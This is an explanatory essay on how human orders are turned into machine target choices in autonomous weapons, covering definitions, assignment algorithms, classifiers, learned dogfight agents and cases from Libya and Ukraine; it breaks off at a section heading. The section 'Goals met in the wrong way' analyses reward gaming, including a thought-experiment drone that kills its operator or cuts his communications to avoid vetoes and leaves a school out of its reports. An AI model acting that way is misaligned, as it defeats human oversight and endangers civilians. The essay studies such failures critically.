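# Human goals, machine tactics: how authority is divided in autonomous weapons

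## What does it mean to give a weapon a goal instead of a target?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects targets and uses force against them without further human intervention. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), counts some existing weapons among them, including mines, automatic guns that defend ships against missiles, and some loitering munitions (drones that circle an area until a target appears). Apart from mines, militaries have mostly used these weapons against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians and with an operator watching. The ICRC sees those constraints loosening, while militaries bring swarms and artificial intelligence into targeting.

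People who use an autonomous weapon still give it an order. They may name the target to destroy, or they may name only an objective, which is a result they want, and leave the tactics to the machine: the choice of target, weapon, route and timing. How far they can divide authority this way, and what they still control afterward, depends largely on which decisions they hand over.

### One order, three weapons

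Suppose the order is "let no armoured vehicle cross this bridge for the next twelve hours". It specifies a place, a period, a class of object and a result, but leaves open which vehicle, if any, will be attacked.

An officer could carry out the order with a remotely piloted drone. The pilot watches the approach road through the camera, concludes that a shape on it is an enemy armoured vehicle, and fires. Or an operator could choose a vehicle and launch a guided missile that steers itself to that vehicle. A third option is a system that receives only the order. People give it a description of armoured vehicles, a boundary around the bridge and a time limit, then switch it on. Nobody has chosen a particular vehicle, because any vehicle the system attacks may still be forty kilometres away.

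| Decision | Remotely piloted drone | Missile fired at a chosen vehicle | System given only the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which vehicle to attack | Pilot | Operator, before launch | System |
| Whether it really is an enemy armoured vehicle | Pilot, from the video | Operator, before launch | System, by comparison with a stored description |
| When to strike | Pilot | Operator, by launching | System |
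| How to reach the vehicle | Pilot, perhaps with software help | Missile | System |
| When the watch ends | Commander | Commander | Commander, through the twelve-hour limit |
| Why the bridge must stay closed | Commander | Commander | Commander |

### From finding to striking

Armed forces select targets in several steps. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law, describes NATO's procedure in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). Political guidance determines which sets of targets anyone may consider. Staff then locate candidates, study each one, test the supporting intelligence and check that the law allows an attack. They nominate and rank the candidates that remain. Immediately before the strike, the people operating the weapon must confirm that the object in front of them is the one the staff approved.

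For targets that appear at short notice, the same tests are condensed into a sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit, assess. At the bridge, it would run roughly as follows. A sensor detects movement on the road (find). A person or program works out where the object is and what it is (fix), then follows it as it passes behind trees (track). Next come the decision to attack it and with what (target), and the attack itself (engage). Afterwards, people collect any intelligence the strike has produced (exploit) and judge whether the vehicle can still move (assess).

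Machines have long done parts of this. The think tank CNAS (2021) lists functions that the US military has automated over the decades: acquiring and tracking potential targets, alerting operators to them, ranking selected targets, timing the shot, and guiding the weapon as it nears the target. So we learn little about who chose the target from knowing that software was used somewhere in the sequence.

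Even where the machine chooses, Sari points out, people have done some of the selecting beforehand. They have built the target profile, which is the set of sensor characteristics that the weapon treats as marking a target, and set how close a match must be before it fires. The ICRC gives as examples the shape, speed, heat or radar signature of a type of military vehicle. For the bridge, the profile might combine length, engine heat and the outline of a turret. If the designers demand a very close match, some tanks under camouflage nets will get across, but if they accept a loose one, the system may fire at a bulldozer.

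A target profile, however carefully written, describes a category, and someone or something must still confirm that the object about to be struck belongs to it. Sari calls this confirmation individuation. In his example, knowing that mobile rocket launchers are legitimate targets does not establish that a particular object is a launcher and not an ice-cream van. When a system selects its own targets, only the system can perform this step, because the object appears after people have finished their part.

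### Levels of war

Military doctrine also sorts decisions by purpose. At the strategic level, governments and their most senior commanders set the aims of a war and decide when to start, widen or end it. At the operational level, commanders plan campaigns, working out which battles, where and in what order, would serve those aims. At the tactical level, units fight those battles.

Suppose a government decides to hold a province without striking across the border. This is a strategic decision. The campaign's commander needs twelve hours to bring reinforcements to the near bank, so the commander makes an operational decision to close the bridge to enemy armour until they arrive. The first four rows of the table are tactical. The order to close the bridge is both operational and tactical, because it is part of a campaign plan for the officer who issues it and a tactical task for whoever has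 to watch the bridge.

### What makes a weapon autonomous

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) calls "select and engage after activation" the predominant way to define autonomous weapons. The ICRC uses this definition, as does *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the U.S. Department of Defense's directive on such weapons. In September 2026 the states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty restricting particular kinds of arms, settled on a similar definition. Sari reports in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that their text describes a combination of weapons and other components capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target, resulting in loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The text is non-binding, and Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*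 (2026) reports that in November governments gave themselves two more years to develop an instrument, with no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

Definitions of this kind are functional, meaning that they classify weapons by what happens after activation, regardless of how sophisticated the machinery is. An anti-vehicle mine under the bridge deck counts as an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition, because the passing vehicle sets it off and nobody chose that vehicle. The US directive, however, exempts mines from its rules. Finding its own way to the bridge, or locking on to a vehicle that an operator has chosen, is not enough to make a drone an autonomous weapon. A decision-support system, which proposes targets but leaves the decision to a person, does not qualify either.

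If a human instruction is general enough, the machine selects the targets rather than the person. The US directive defines the limit fairly exactly. An operator may select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and a weapon that only engages tanks in that formation counts as semi-autonomous. A type of target, such as a model of tank, is not a specific target group. According to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations, the chair of the Geneva talks put the same understanding on record in September 2026, distinguishing a formation that the planners themselves identified from a class within which the system determines what to engage. "Destroy the six tanks now refuelling at the depot" therefore leaves the selection with people, whereas "any armoured vehicle on this bridge" describes a class, and a system that acts on it alone is autonomous.

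This definition sets a minimum for autonomy but doesn't limit how broad an order can be. An order to fire at any armoured vehicle on the bridge deck between 02:00 and 02:10 leaves the choice of target to the machine, and so does an order to keep enemy armour out of the whole province for a month. A weapon that carries out either order therefore meets the definition. Under the ten-minute order, a commander could come close to listing everything that might happen. Under the month-long one, the system would face hundreds of vehicles, dozens of roads and fords, refugees, ceasefires and changes of season. The ICRC also treats breadth as separate from autonomy, and asks for limits on types of target and on the duration, scale and geographic scope of use.

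Even when people send a weapon to a single site on a single flight, its software may still choose what to hit, as one reported case suggests. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone struck a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Outlook India, summarising an investigation by The New York Times, reports that operators directed the drone to the station and that software on board then selected the precise target, apparently propane tanks. The evidence comes from recovered wreckage and from Ukrainian officials and specialists, and Russia has not publicly confirmed the account.

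The September text also defines autonomous weapons by capability, which the chair describes as "what a system is capable of doing", whatever its designers intended. Sari notes that this definition could apply broadly to networked equipment. At the bridge, a camera on a hill, a classifier in a truck and a launcher ten kilometres back might together form the autonomous weapon, and the next strike might use a different camera. Equipment falls under the definition because of what it can do, although the order determines how much freedom it has on a given night.

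### The "loop"

Public debate mostly uses different terms. A human is "in the loop" if the weapon engages only targets a person has selected, "on the loop" if the weapon selects its own targets while a person monitors it and can halt it, and "out of the loop" if the weapon needs no human input after activation. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches these terms to the directive's semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and autonomous weapons.

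The labels "in the loop" and "on the loop" can mislead. "In" refers only to the choice of target, but many readers take it to mean human control from start to finish. The Congressional Research Service classes fire-and-forget missiles as "in the loop" because a person identified the target. Yet the operator may have no way to stop such a missile after launch, whereas the supervisor of an "on the loop" gun can intervene throughout the fight.

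Michael Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, suggests abandoning all three phrases. He worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the US directive in 2023, and he writes that its drafters deliberately left out "human in the loop". He objects that the phrase implies continuous oversight at the tactical level, which even ordinary weapons lack. People also use it to mean different things. At the operational level, someone always approves the mission and sends the forces, so in that sense a human is always in the loop. He prefers to speak of human judgement. For example, a commander authorises the use of Phalanx, a gun that has protected American warships since 1980, and an operator switches it to automatic when more threats arrive than a person could handle. He applies the same reasoning to a future uncrewed aircraft that is cleared to attack enemy bombers and launches missiles once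 it identifies them, where the commander who authorised the mission is responsible for the result.

Horowitz openly wants fewer obstacles to fielding such weapons, but his criticism of the vocabulary is sound. The replacement, "human judgement", also has a gap. It covers both the ten-minute order at the bridge, which a responsible person authorised, and the month in the province, which a responsible person would have authorised too, unless someone specifies how much that person could foresee when giving the order. Much of the dispute over meaningful human control, the demand that people keep more than nominal control over the use of force, concerns this question of foresight.

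### Target, method, objective

Tactical autonomy is a machine's freedom to choose tactics for an objective that humans have set. Strategic autonomy is its freedom to set or change objectives, including deciding when to start, widen or stop the use of force. Diplomats use "strategic autonomy" in an unrelated sense, to mean the ability of a state or the European Union to act without depending on its allies.

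Suppose the enemy gives up on the bridge and starts loading tanks onto a ferry two kilometres downstream. A system with only tactical autonomy keeps guarding the bridge, and perhaps reports the ferry. A system with strategic autonomy might move to the ferry because it infers that its commander wanted no armour on the near bank. It might also continue past its twelve-hour limit. "Strategic" here means having authority over the objective, however small, whereas in military doctrine the word refers to war aims, which neither step changes.

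People can therefore delegate the choice of target, the choice of method and the power to change the objective separately. The mine under the bridge selects its victim but has no choice of method. Ukraine's newer interceptor drones reverse this arrangement. According to the country's defence ministry, as Outlook India reports, the operator selects the incoming drone and gives the command, and the interceptor then guides itself to the target and engages it. A system given only the bridge order chooses both the target and the method, and it may have more methods available than its owners expect. Collapsing the bridge would satisfy the order, if the system carries a large enough warhead and nobody has ruled that out.

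Of the three powers, the US directive most clearly withholds the power to change the objective. A weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended must break off or ask for further input. But a machine can gain this power without the other two. Planning software could shift the whole watch from the bridge to the ferry without asking, while an operator still approves every shot. The weapon would not be autonomous under the functional definition, even though the software had changed the objective.

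## How does a human order become a machine's choice of action?

Most planning software cannot act on a sentence like the order to close the bridge. It needs coordinates, times, categories and numbers. People enter some of these when they prepare the mission, engineers entered others long before, and the software computes the rest. The table shows the steps from the bridge order to a strike. In practice the steps overlap, and a system repeats them as the situation changes.

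| Step | People set | Software computes |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Area, hours, target profile, priorities, prohibitions | Nothing, unless software also translates the order |
| Planning | Which tasks are available, and the conditions for each | Which tasks the objective needs, and in what order |
| Assignment | The value of each target or defended site | Which weapon takes which task |
| Classification | The threshold for a match | A score for each object |
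| Action and replanning | When to stop, when to ask a person | Route, moment, next move |

*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that nobody has yet fielded a machine that does all of this on board. When many drones fly at once, higher-level orchestration software assigns their tasks.

### From the order to a plan

A specification needs more detail than the order contains: a boundary on a map, a start and end time, a target profile, a ranking in case several vehicles arrive together, and a list of prohibitions, such as no firing near the clinic on the east bank and no damage to the bridge itself. Whoever fills these in makes decisions that the order left open. A human subordinate could fall back on the commander's intent, but software has only the entries that somebody made. Australian doctrine defines commander's intent as a concise statement of the operation's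 purpose, method and end state, according to *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026).

The software removes prohibited options before it compares the rest. It represents each priority as a number in that comparison, so a large enough number for another factor can outweigh a priority.

A planner then looks for a series of tasks that would produce the result. In the textbook version, engineers give it a library of tasks, each listed with what must be true before it starts and what will be true after it ends. Watching the road requires a drone with a working camera and yields a track of whatever moves there. Engaging a vehicle requires a track, a match with the profile and a position inside the boundary. The planner links such tasks until the last one produces the result. The finished plan might require one drone over the road, a second on its way to relieve the first,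 and two weapons in reserve.

The software produced that plan from conditions that people wrote. If engaging a vehicle also requires an operator's confirmation, every plan the software can produce includes that step. If engineers left that condition out, a plan can be complete without confirmation.

### Two interceptors, three threats

Next, the software divides weapons among tasks, which operations researchers call the weapon-target assignment problem. Its defensive form is the easiest to work through by hand, and it shows how a number a person typed in can lead to an outcome nobody ordered.

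Suppose several threats are flying toward several sites. People have given each site a value, V. One interceptor stops its threat with probability p, so n interceptors fired together all miss with probability (1 − p)^n, provided their chances are independent. The software looks for the allocation with the smallest expected loss, which is the sum, over all incoming threats, of

V × (1 − p)^n

This version applies to interceptors of a single type. Norkin (2026), in *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection*, derives it from a more general version in which p differs for each pairing of weapon and target.

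Take two interceptors with p = 0.8, and three threats heading for sites A, B and C. These are the expected losses for the four allocations worth considering:

| Interceptors for A, B, C | Site values 10, 6, 3 | Site values 10, 1.5, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | **6.2** | 3.3 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 8.6 | 3.7 |
| 2, 0, 0 | 9.4 | **2.9** |
| 0, 1, 1 | 11.8 | 10.5 |

With the first set of values, the software sends one interceptor to A's threat and one to B's, for an expected loss of 2 + 1.2 + 3 = 6.2. C is undefended because there are only two interceptors. Then somebody revises the values to 10, 1.5 and 1, and the software sends both interceptors to A's threat, leaving B undefended too. Nobody ordered it to leave B undefended, and the person who changed B's value may have meant only that B matters less than it used to.

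The result follows from how much less a second shot saves than a first. The first interceptor for a site saves p × V. The second saves only p × (1 − p) × V, because it matters only if the first one misses. At p = 0.8, a second shot for A saves 1.6, while a first shot for B saves 4.8 under the old values and 1.2 under the new ones. B loses its interceptor once B's value drops below 2, or in general below (1 − p) times A's value.

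That cut-off also changes with p. If bad weather reduces an interceptor's chance of success to 0.3, both interceptors go to A again, even though nobody has changed the values from the original 10, 6 and 3.

An officer could work this out for three sites, but it gets much harder, even for a computer, with dozens of sites and several kinds of interceptor. *Distributed Marginal Return* (2026) cites a proof that the general problem is NP-complete, meaning that nobody knows a method that solves every large case exactly in reasonable time. Designers therefore often use approximations, so two programs given the same values may defend different sites.

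In the worked example, unequal values cause the concentration on A. *On the problem of assigning multiple interceptors over multiple aerial threats* (Hong, 2026) proves that when all threats are alike, all interceptors are alike and everything launches in one salvo, the best policy is to spread the interceptors as evenly as possible. With 21 interceptors, ten threats and p = 0.8, an even spread misses 3.7 per cent of the threats on average, compared with 17.4 per cent for random assignment. Setting equal values is also a choice, because the defence then treats a power station and an empty warehouse alike.

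People who don't want B abandoned can require a minimum chance of interception there, which Norkin includes as an option for any site. If B's minimum is 0.8, the software must go back to one interceptor per site, which raises the expected loss from 2.9 to 3.3. He also describes a version that adds a penalty for every interceptor fired. If the penalty is 2, on the same scale as the sites' values, the software fires one interceptor to defend A and holds the other, leaving B undefended, because a second shot for either site would reduce the expected loss by less than 2.

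### Scores and thresholds

All of this assumes that the software has recognised the objects correctly. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes deep-learning models that can recognise tanks, aircraft and soldiers in live sensor feeds. Engineers train such a model, called a classifier, on labelled examples. The classifier then scores how well each object fits a class. People decide how close the match must be, and the software applies that decision as a minimum score.

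The proportion of objects above the threshold that are tanks depends partly on who uses the road, so a threshold of 0.9 does not mean that nine in ten are tanks. Suppose that, at its chosen threshold, a classifier recognises 90 per cent of armoured vehicles and mistakes 2 per cent of other vehicles for armoured ones. On a road where 10 vehicles in 1,000 are armoured, it marks 9 of them and about 20 others. If 900 in 1,000 are armoured, the same classifier at the same threshold marks 810 of them and 2 others. An officer who approved the threshold after a test against a tank column would learn little about how it performs on a road full of refugees, and the traffic at the bridge could change from one to the other within the twelve hours.

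### Acting and replanning

Once an object passes the threshold and the other conditions hold, the system acts, and its sensors feed the result back into the plan. This feedback usually helps. In the example with the values 10, 1.5 and 1, suppose there is time to fire one interceptor for A and see whether it hits before using the second. The first hits four times in five, which leaves the second free for B. If the first misses, the second also goes to A. The expected loss falls from 2.9 to 1.94.

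The drawback is that nobody can predict the second shot from the specification, because it depends on an event that happens after people have finished their part. People can still set the conditions for stopping: the end of the twelve hours, a limit on the number of shots, a lost radio link, or a situation in which every remaining option is prohibited.

### Tactics that nobody wrote

In the methods described so far, people wrote the rule for combining the numbers, even if they could not foresee its result. With reinforcement learning, they write a reward and leave the rule to training. An agent, here the program flying an aircraft, receives a description of the situation, picks a manoeuvre and gets a number as its reward. Over a great many simulated fights, training adjusts the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions in each situation) to maximise the expected sum of rewards, usually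 with later rewards counting for somewhat less than early ones. The finished program contains no line telling it to turn toward the opponent, so if it does turn, it does so because turning led to higher total rewards in training.

The AlphaDogfight trials are the best-known military demonstration, though they are now six years old. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, gave eight teams less than a year to build agents that would fly simulated F-16s in one-on-one close combat. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021), a paper from one of the competitors, reports that the entries ranged from hand-written rules to pure machine learning. That competitor's agent switched among several learned policies, each specialised for part of a fight. The agent from Heron Systems, a small Maryland company, beat the other seven and then won all five fights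 against an experienced F-16 pilot, according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020).

Heron trained its agent for about five weeks. According to Aviation Week's *DARPA: AI's Dogfighting Win Shows Potential For Teaming With Humans*, the agent fought billions of dogfights against a league of 102 others, which the company had given different rewards and ways of controlling the aircraft. This training produced a head-on gun attack. Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations* describes the agent turning toward its opponent at once, flying straight at it while firing, and veering away at the last moment.

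American training rules forbid human pilots to pass within 500 feet of each other or to take gunshots at angles too close to head-on. DARPA's simulation left these rules out, and both sides routinely broke them, the programme's manager told Aviation Week. The losing pilot, call sign Banger, thought that habits from training had kept him out of positions that the agent was free to exploit.

Other features of the simulation also suited the agent. It had perfect information about both aircraft and did not have to pull a trigger. It scored a hit by keeping the opponent inside a cone one degree wide and 3,000 feet long, which rewards very fine steering. DARPA's manager called the simulation a "limited environment".

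Whether the head-on attack was a flaw depends on the purpose of the flight, which the simulation did not include. For practice flights with people on board, it plainly was a flaw. In real combat the training limits would not apply, and Banger said he would love to have an autonomous aircraft take that shot for him. The developers could change what the agents did once they noticed a problem. When defending, Heron's earlier agents had dropped to the minimum altitude almost half the time, which counted as a crash. The company made fixing this its priority before the final, and when Banger dragged the fifth fight down to that altitude, the agent stayed above it.

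Later tests moved learned agents into a real aircraft, the X-62A VISTA, a heavily modified F-16. After the first flights, DARPA (2023) reported "some differences" from the simulated results. Kohler's Air Force account, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (2024), counts 21 test flights and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. In September 2023 the aircraft flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. The two came as close as 2,000 feet, far outside the 500-foot limit that the simulation had ignored, and the safety pilots on board never had to switch the AI off. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI flown fighter jet* (2024) reports that officials would not say how often the AI won. The flights are fair evidence that a learned agent can fly close combat under supervision without an accident, but almost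 no evidence about whether its tactics beat a human's outside a simulator.

In 2026 the agents began flying without perfect information. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) claims 27 AI-controlled intercepts of a live jet over eight flights, by the manufacturer's own count, with the agent using an onboard infrared sensor. According to EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, a parallel series of flights tested safety rules that stop an agent from exceeding limits its users have set. These rules are prohibitions outside the learned policy, and they restore the kind of limit that AlphaDogfight lacked. By July an agent was also flying an F-16 converted from the ordinary fleet, with a pilot who could take over by flipping a switch. Even so, the programme's manager said in DARPA's announcement (2026) that "many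 hard questions remain" about how such agents would perform in war and how far anyone could trust them.

### Language models as translators

Somebody still has to turn the order into a specification, and researchers are trying to use large language models to do this. The models' performance depends heavily on how much the order leaves implicit.

Language models do best with short, explicit commands. *Beyond touch-based human-machine interface* (2025) studies an industrial machine that takes instructions in plain language. GPT-5 executed 48 of 50 commands correctly, and two models with openly available weights executed 45 each. In one error, the model was told to adjust the motor speed *to* 30 but used the tool that changes a setting *by* a given amount. GPT-5 is more than a year old, and newer models may well do better. But even at 96 per cent accuracy per command, a plan of twenty commands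 would be completed without a mistake only 44 per cent of the time, if errors are independent.

A drone mission requires a long chain of actions. *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (2026) tested six models on four swarm missions that people had described in ordinary language. The models performed reliably over long runs only with a separate layer between model and drones. This layer consisted of fixed tools with defined inputs, so the model could choose among actions but not invent them.

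Another approach is to have the model translate the order into a formal language, so that ordinary software can check plans against it. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, finds that models write grammatically valid formulas more than 90 per cent of the time. Getting the meaning right is harder, and the survey found no study with an error rate below 10 per cent on open-ended tasks. For example, a model might translate "do not fire until the convoy has passed" as "fire once the convoy has passed". That formula is valid, but it turns a prohibition into a command, so software that checks plans against it will approve a plan to fire.

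*A Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed to catch such errors before anything moves. In a simulated military checkpoint, a search program finds the standing rules relevant to a command, a language model proposes an action, and a second model checks the proposal against the rules. If told to send everything to the east gate, the system should find the rule that every gate keeps at least one unit, and hold some back. The best of four small models had a 100 per cent success rate.

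This design has two weak points. The search passes on only the three rules whose wording most resembles the command, so a relevant rule worded differently may never reach either model. The second model is the same language model as the first with different instructions, so the two are likely to make the same errors of interpretation.

Campaign-level orders leave far more unstated. In *MA-Bench*, Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues (2026) gave twenty models the papers a military planning staff would receive in each of ten invented crises, and asked for a mission analysis. A mission analysis sets out the staff's tasks, limits, assumptions and risks before anyone proposes a plan. Planning experts had written 1,257 requirements for a sound analysis, and another model graded the responses against them. The best model met 62 per cent of the requirements.

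Pooled across models, the success rate was 58 per cent where a single document stated the answer and 33 per cent where the model had to infer it. Models did comparatively well on constraints and restraints, which a machine would receive as prohibitions, but still missed more than a quarter of those requirements. About six in ten failures were omissions, which are hard to catch because they leave no wrong sentence for a reviewer to find.

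In one scenario, the mission is to protect civilians in Cuba. The scenario also includes an order to plan for regime change, which may go ahead only if the national leadership later decides on it. An analysis that treats regime change as part of the mission fails one of the requirements, because software working from it would pursue an objective that nobody had authorised.

The benchmark contains no analyses by human staffs, so it cannot show whether people would do better. The expert planners who checked the grading agreed with one another only moderately. The benchmark also tests staff papers rather than instructions to machines. Still, its results fit the other studies in that models handle what an order states much better than what it leaves unstated.

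### Goals met in the wrong way

Even a flawless translation would carry over any omission in the order. Suppose the officer who ordered the bridge closed wanted to use it next week, but didn't say so because any subordinate would have known. The software can attack vehicles as they arrive, which has a 95 per cent chance of keeping all armour off the bridge for twelve hours, or bring down the span, which has a 99 per cent chance. If the specification scores only that chance, software that works correctly will bring down the span.

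The officer could add a penalty for damaging the bridge, and any penalty above 0.04 would reverse the machine's choice. But a large enough gain can still outweigh a penalty. If a much larger column appears and the chance of stopping it vehicle by vehicle falls to 60 per cent, a penalty of 0.1 is no longer enough, and the machine destroys the bridge. A prohibition would protect the bridge in both cases, even if the officer would rather lose it than let the column across. Choosing between a penalty and a prohibition means deciding in advance how much the bridge is worth in situations nobody has imagined yet.

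Learning makes omissions of this kind more likely to matter. A planning staff considers a handful of options and rejects the absurd ones without discussion. Training runs through billions of attempts and keeps whatever scores well, so it has many chances to find any gap in the reward.

A story from 2023 is often cited as proof that this has already happened with a weapon, but the events in it never took place, even in simulation. A US Air Force colonel told a conference about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. In his account, the drone killed its operator because the operator kept forbidding strikes. When its trainers penalized that, it destroyed the communications tower the operator used to contact it. The colonel later explained that he had described a thought experiment, and the Air Force denied running any such test.

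The thought experiment is sound. If a drone earns points only for destroying sites, every veto by its operator denies it points, and anything that prevents vetoes raises its score. Penalizing one way of preventing vetoes leaves the others open. The designers could instead award points only for strikes the operator approved, so that silencing the operator would gain the drone nothing. But the drone would then score higher for anything that made approval more likely, including leaving a school next to the missile site out of its report.

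## How much do the systems now in use decide for themselves?

Weapons in actual use have had less freedom to act unexpectedly than the drone in the colonel's thought experiment, although some have chosen their own targets for more than forty years. The table compares seven of them, each in its most autonomous mode.

| System | Who sets the goal | Area and time | What counts as a target | Who picks the individual target | Can people call it off? |
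|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx gun | Ship's crew | A mile or two around the ship, while switched on | Fast objects on course for the ship | Gun | Yes |
| Aegis | Ship's captain | Missile range, while switched on | Radar tracks that fit the crew's rules | System | Yes, before launch |
| Harpy | Launching unit | A set area, for hours | Radar signals of preset kinds | Munition | No, in the original version |
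| Kargu-2 in Libya | Government-aligned forces | Unknown | Unknown | Unproven | Unknown |
| Ukrainian drone with last-mile guidance | Unit commander | One target, at the end of one flight | Whatever the pilot marked | Pilot | Only while the link works |
| V2U | Russian unit | Up to about 100 km, one flight | Not public | Drone, according to Ukrainian intelligence | Disputed |
| AI-equipped Molniya | Operators | One site, one flight | Reportedly propane tanks, among other objects | Drone, reportedly | No, if it has no antenna |

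People set the goal for every system in the table, but the other columns vary independently. Phalanx picks every target itself, but its crew can stop it while it is firing. A Ukrainian drone on its final approach attacks only what a pilot has marked, but it may be impossible to call back.

### Ships and radars

Phalanx shoots at missiles that have got past a ship's other defences. Its radar searches the nearby sky, and its computer uses each object's speed and course to work out whether it threatens the ship. In automatic mode the system then fires the gun, tracks the shells by radar to correct its aim, and stops once the threat has gone. A missile flying a little below the speed of sound covers the last two kilometres in about seven seconds, so nobody could sensibly approve each burst.

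The gun's target profile consists of little more than speed and course, and the gun cannot identify what it detects. The profile works because very few harmless things fly fast and straight at a warship. A friendly aircraft might, so crews have good reason to leave automatic mode off until they expect an attack.

Aegis, a combat system on American and some allied warships, requires its crew to specify more. It connects a long-range radar to several kinds of missile. The crew write rules in advance for which radar tracks count as threats, using features such as speed, height and direction, and they choose how much the computer may do on its own. In most settings, a person must still act before Aegis launches a missile. In the most automatic setting, it fires at any track that fits the rules unless somebody intervenes. Aegis also divides its missiles among incoming threats, so it already solves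 the assignment problem from the previous section on a single ship and acts on the answer.

Harpy is an Israeli loitering munition used for attack. Its crew launch it from a truck toward an area they have chosen. It circles there for hours, searching for radar signals, and dives on a transmitter whose signal matches one in its library. The crew don't know which radar it will hit, or whether any will switch on. Authority is divided as in the bridge order, but the target profile is much easier because air-defence radars are distinctive and civilians don't operate them.

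Even so, a radio signal carries no information about the transmitter's surroundings, and a radar parked next to a clinic emits the same kind of signal as one in an empty field. The manufacturer's later Harop has a camera and a link to an operator, who can choose the target and abandon the attack. A person can therefore make a decision that was automated in the older weapon.

### What happened in Libya

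Kargu-2 is a small four-rotor drone with an explosive charge, made by the Turkish company STM. In March 2021 the United Nations Panel of Experts on Libya reported that forces aligned with the government in Tripoli had pursued retreating convoys the year before, using remotely operated combat drones or lethal autonomous weapons "such as the STM Kargu-2". The panel said the users of the autonomous weapons had programmed them to attack without a data connection to an operator.

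The panel's sentence lists two kinds of weapon as alternatives. It describes how the autonomous kind was set up, but it doesn't identify any attack in which a Kargu-2 picked its own target, and the panel didn't name anyone killed by one. Many news reports still presented this as the first case of a machine choosing to kill a person. The panel also published pictures of the weapon's remains, which are good evidence that somebody used it in Libya, but not of which mode they used.

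STM's chief executive later insisted that the drone cannot attack until an operator presses a button. He had a commercial reason to say so, as the company did when it earlier advertised the drone's autonomy. The software's settings on the day would settle the question, but nobody has published them.

### The last seconds of flight

Most small attack drones in Ukraine depend on a radio link, and jamming often breaks it as the drone nears its target. The usual solution is last-mile guidance, in which a pilot finds and marks a target in the video and onboard software steers the drone the rest of the way if the signal then fails, as the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua explains. Until now, both armies have used machine vision on a large scale only for this stage, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation.

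CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* also found that Ukraine's forces had made real progress in partial autonomy, especially in the air, but that people remained critical to decisions about whom to engage.

If a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour loses its link 500 metres from a truck, it arrives 18 seconds later. In that time the truck could pull up beside a bus, and the pilot could not call off the attack. But the pilot chose that truck after looking at it, and 18 seconds leave little time for the scene to change. Being unable to call off an attack matters far more when a weapon spends hours in the air, as Harpy does, or picks its target after the link has gone.

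### The V2U

Russia's V2U may do that. It is a propeller-driven loitering munition with a warhead of about three kilograms, and its first known use by Russian forces was in the Sumy region in February 2025. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) collects the technical findings. The drone carries a camera, a downward-facing laser sensor and a small computer built around an Nvidia module. Ukrainian intelligence believes it can navigate by comparing the ground below with stored images when jamming blocks satellite navigation. Estimates of its range run from 40 to 80 kilometres, or at least 100 for a petrol-powered version.

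Hubina (2025), in *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*, quotes Ukrainian intelligence's central claim that the V2U can "autonomously search for and select targets using artificial intelligence". The agency examined captured drones, so its account is better evidence than a manufacturer's brochure, though it is also a combatant's intelligence service. The parts it listed show that the drone could run recognition software, but not what that software does. According to Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine*, it was unclear what the drones had been trained to attack.

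In May 2025 seven V2U drones gathered over the village of Velykyi Burluk, according to Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist who works closely with the military. He said they formed a circle, identifying one another by colours painted on their wings, then dived at vehicles near a parcel office and at people in a market. He believed the drones had detected and selected these targets themselves.

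Long War Journal offers two possible explanations, assuming he was right. The software may have failed to tell civilian vehicles from military ones, or its developers may have programmed it to attack civilian vehicles because soldiers on both sides drive them. A third possibility is that a person picked the targets. The same Ukrainian intelligence findings describe a manual mode, in which an operator flies the V2U by video over the mobile phone network, using a Ukrainian SIM card.

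Analysts disagree about that link. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* cites Ukrainian analysis of intercepted V2Us that found none of the communication parts an operator would need. Russia has altered the design over time, so both accounts could be accurate for different batches, though neither source establishes this. If the drones that dived into the market in Velykyi Burluk had no link, their own software is the likeliest explanation, but if they had one, the attack could have been ordinary remote control.

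Beskrestnov also thought that Russia was flying 30 to 50 V2Us a day partly to train the recognition software. Calibre Defence points out that this would work only if the Russians recovered the drones or received their data in some other way. Recordings stored only on the drone are lost when it explodes. The training theory therefore fits best with a drone that can transmit, which an operator could also steer.

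Such software most easily recognises armoured vehicles and howitzers, which, as Calibre Defence notes, look like little else on a road. But both armies now keep most of these back from the front and move soldiers in ordinary cars and vans. A drone trained to recognise only tanks would therefore find few targets. If its target profile also included cars and vans, it would find many, but those carrying soldiers would look almost the same as civilian ones.

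### Zaporizhzhia, 6 July 2026

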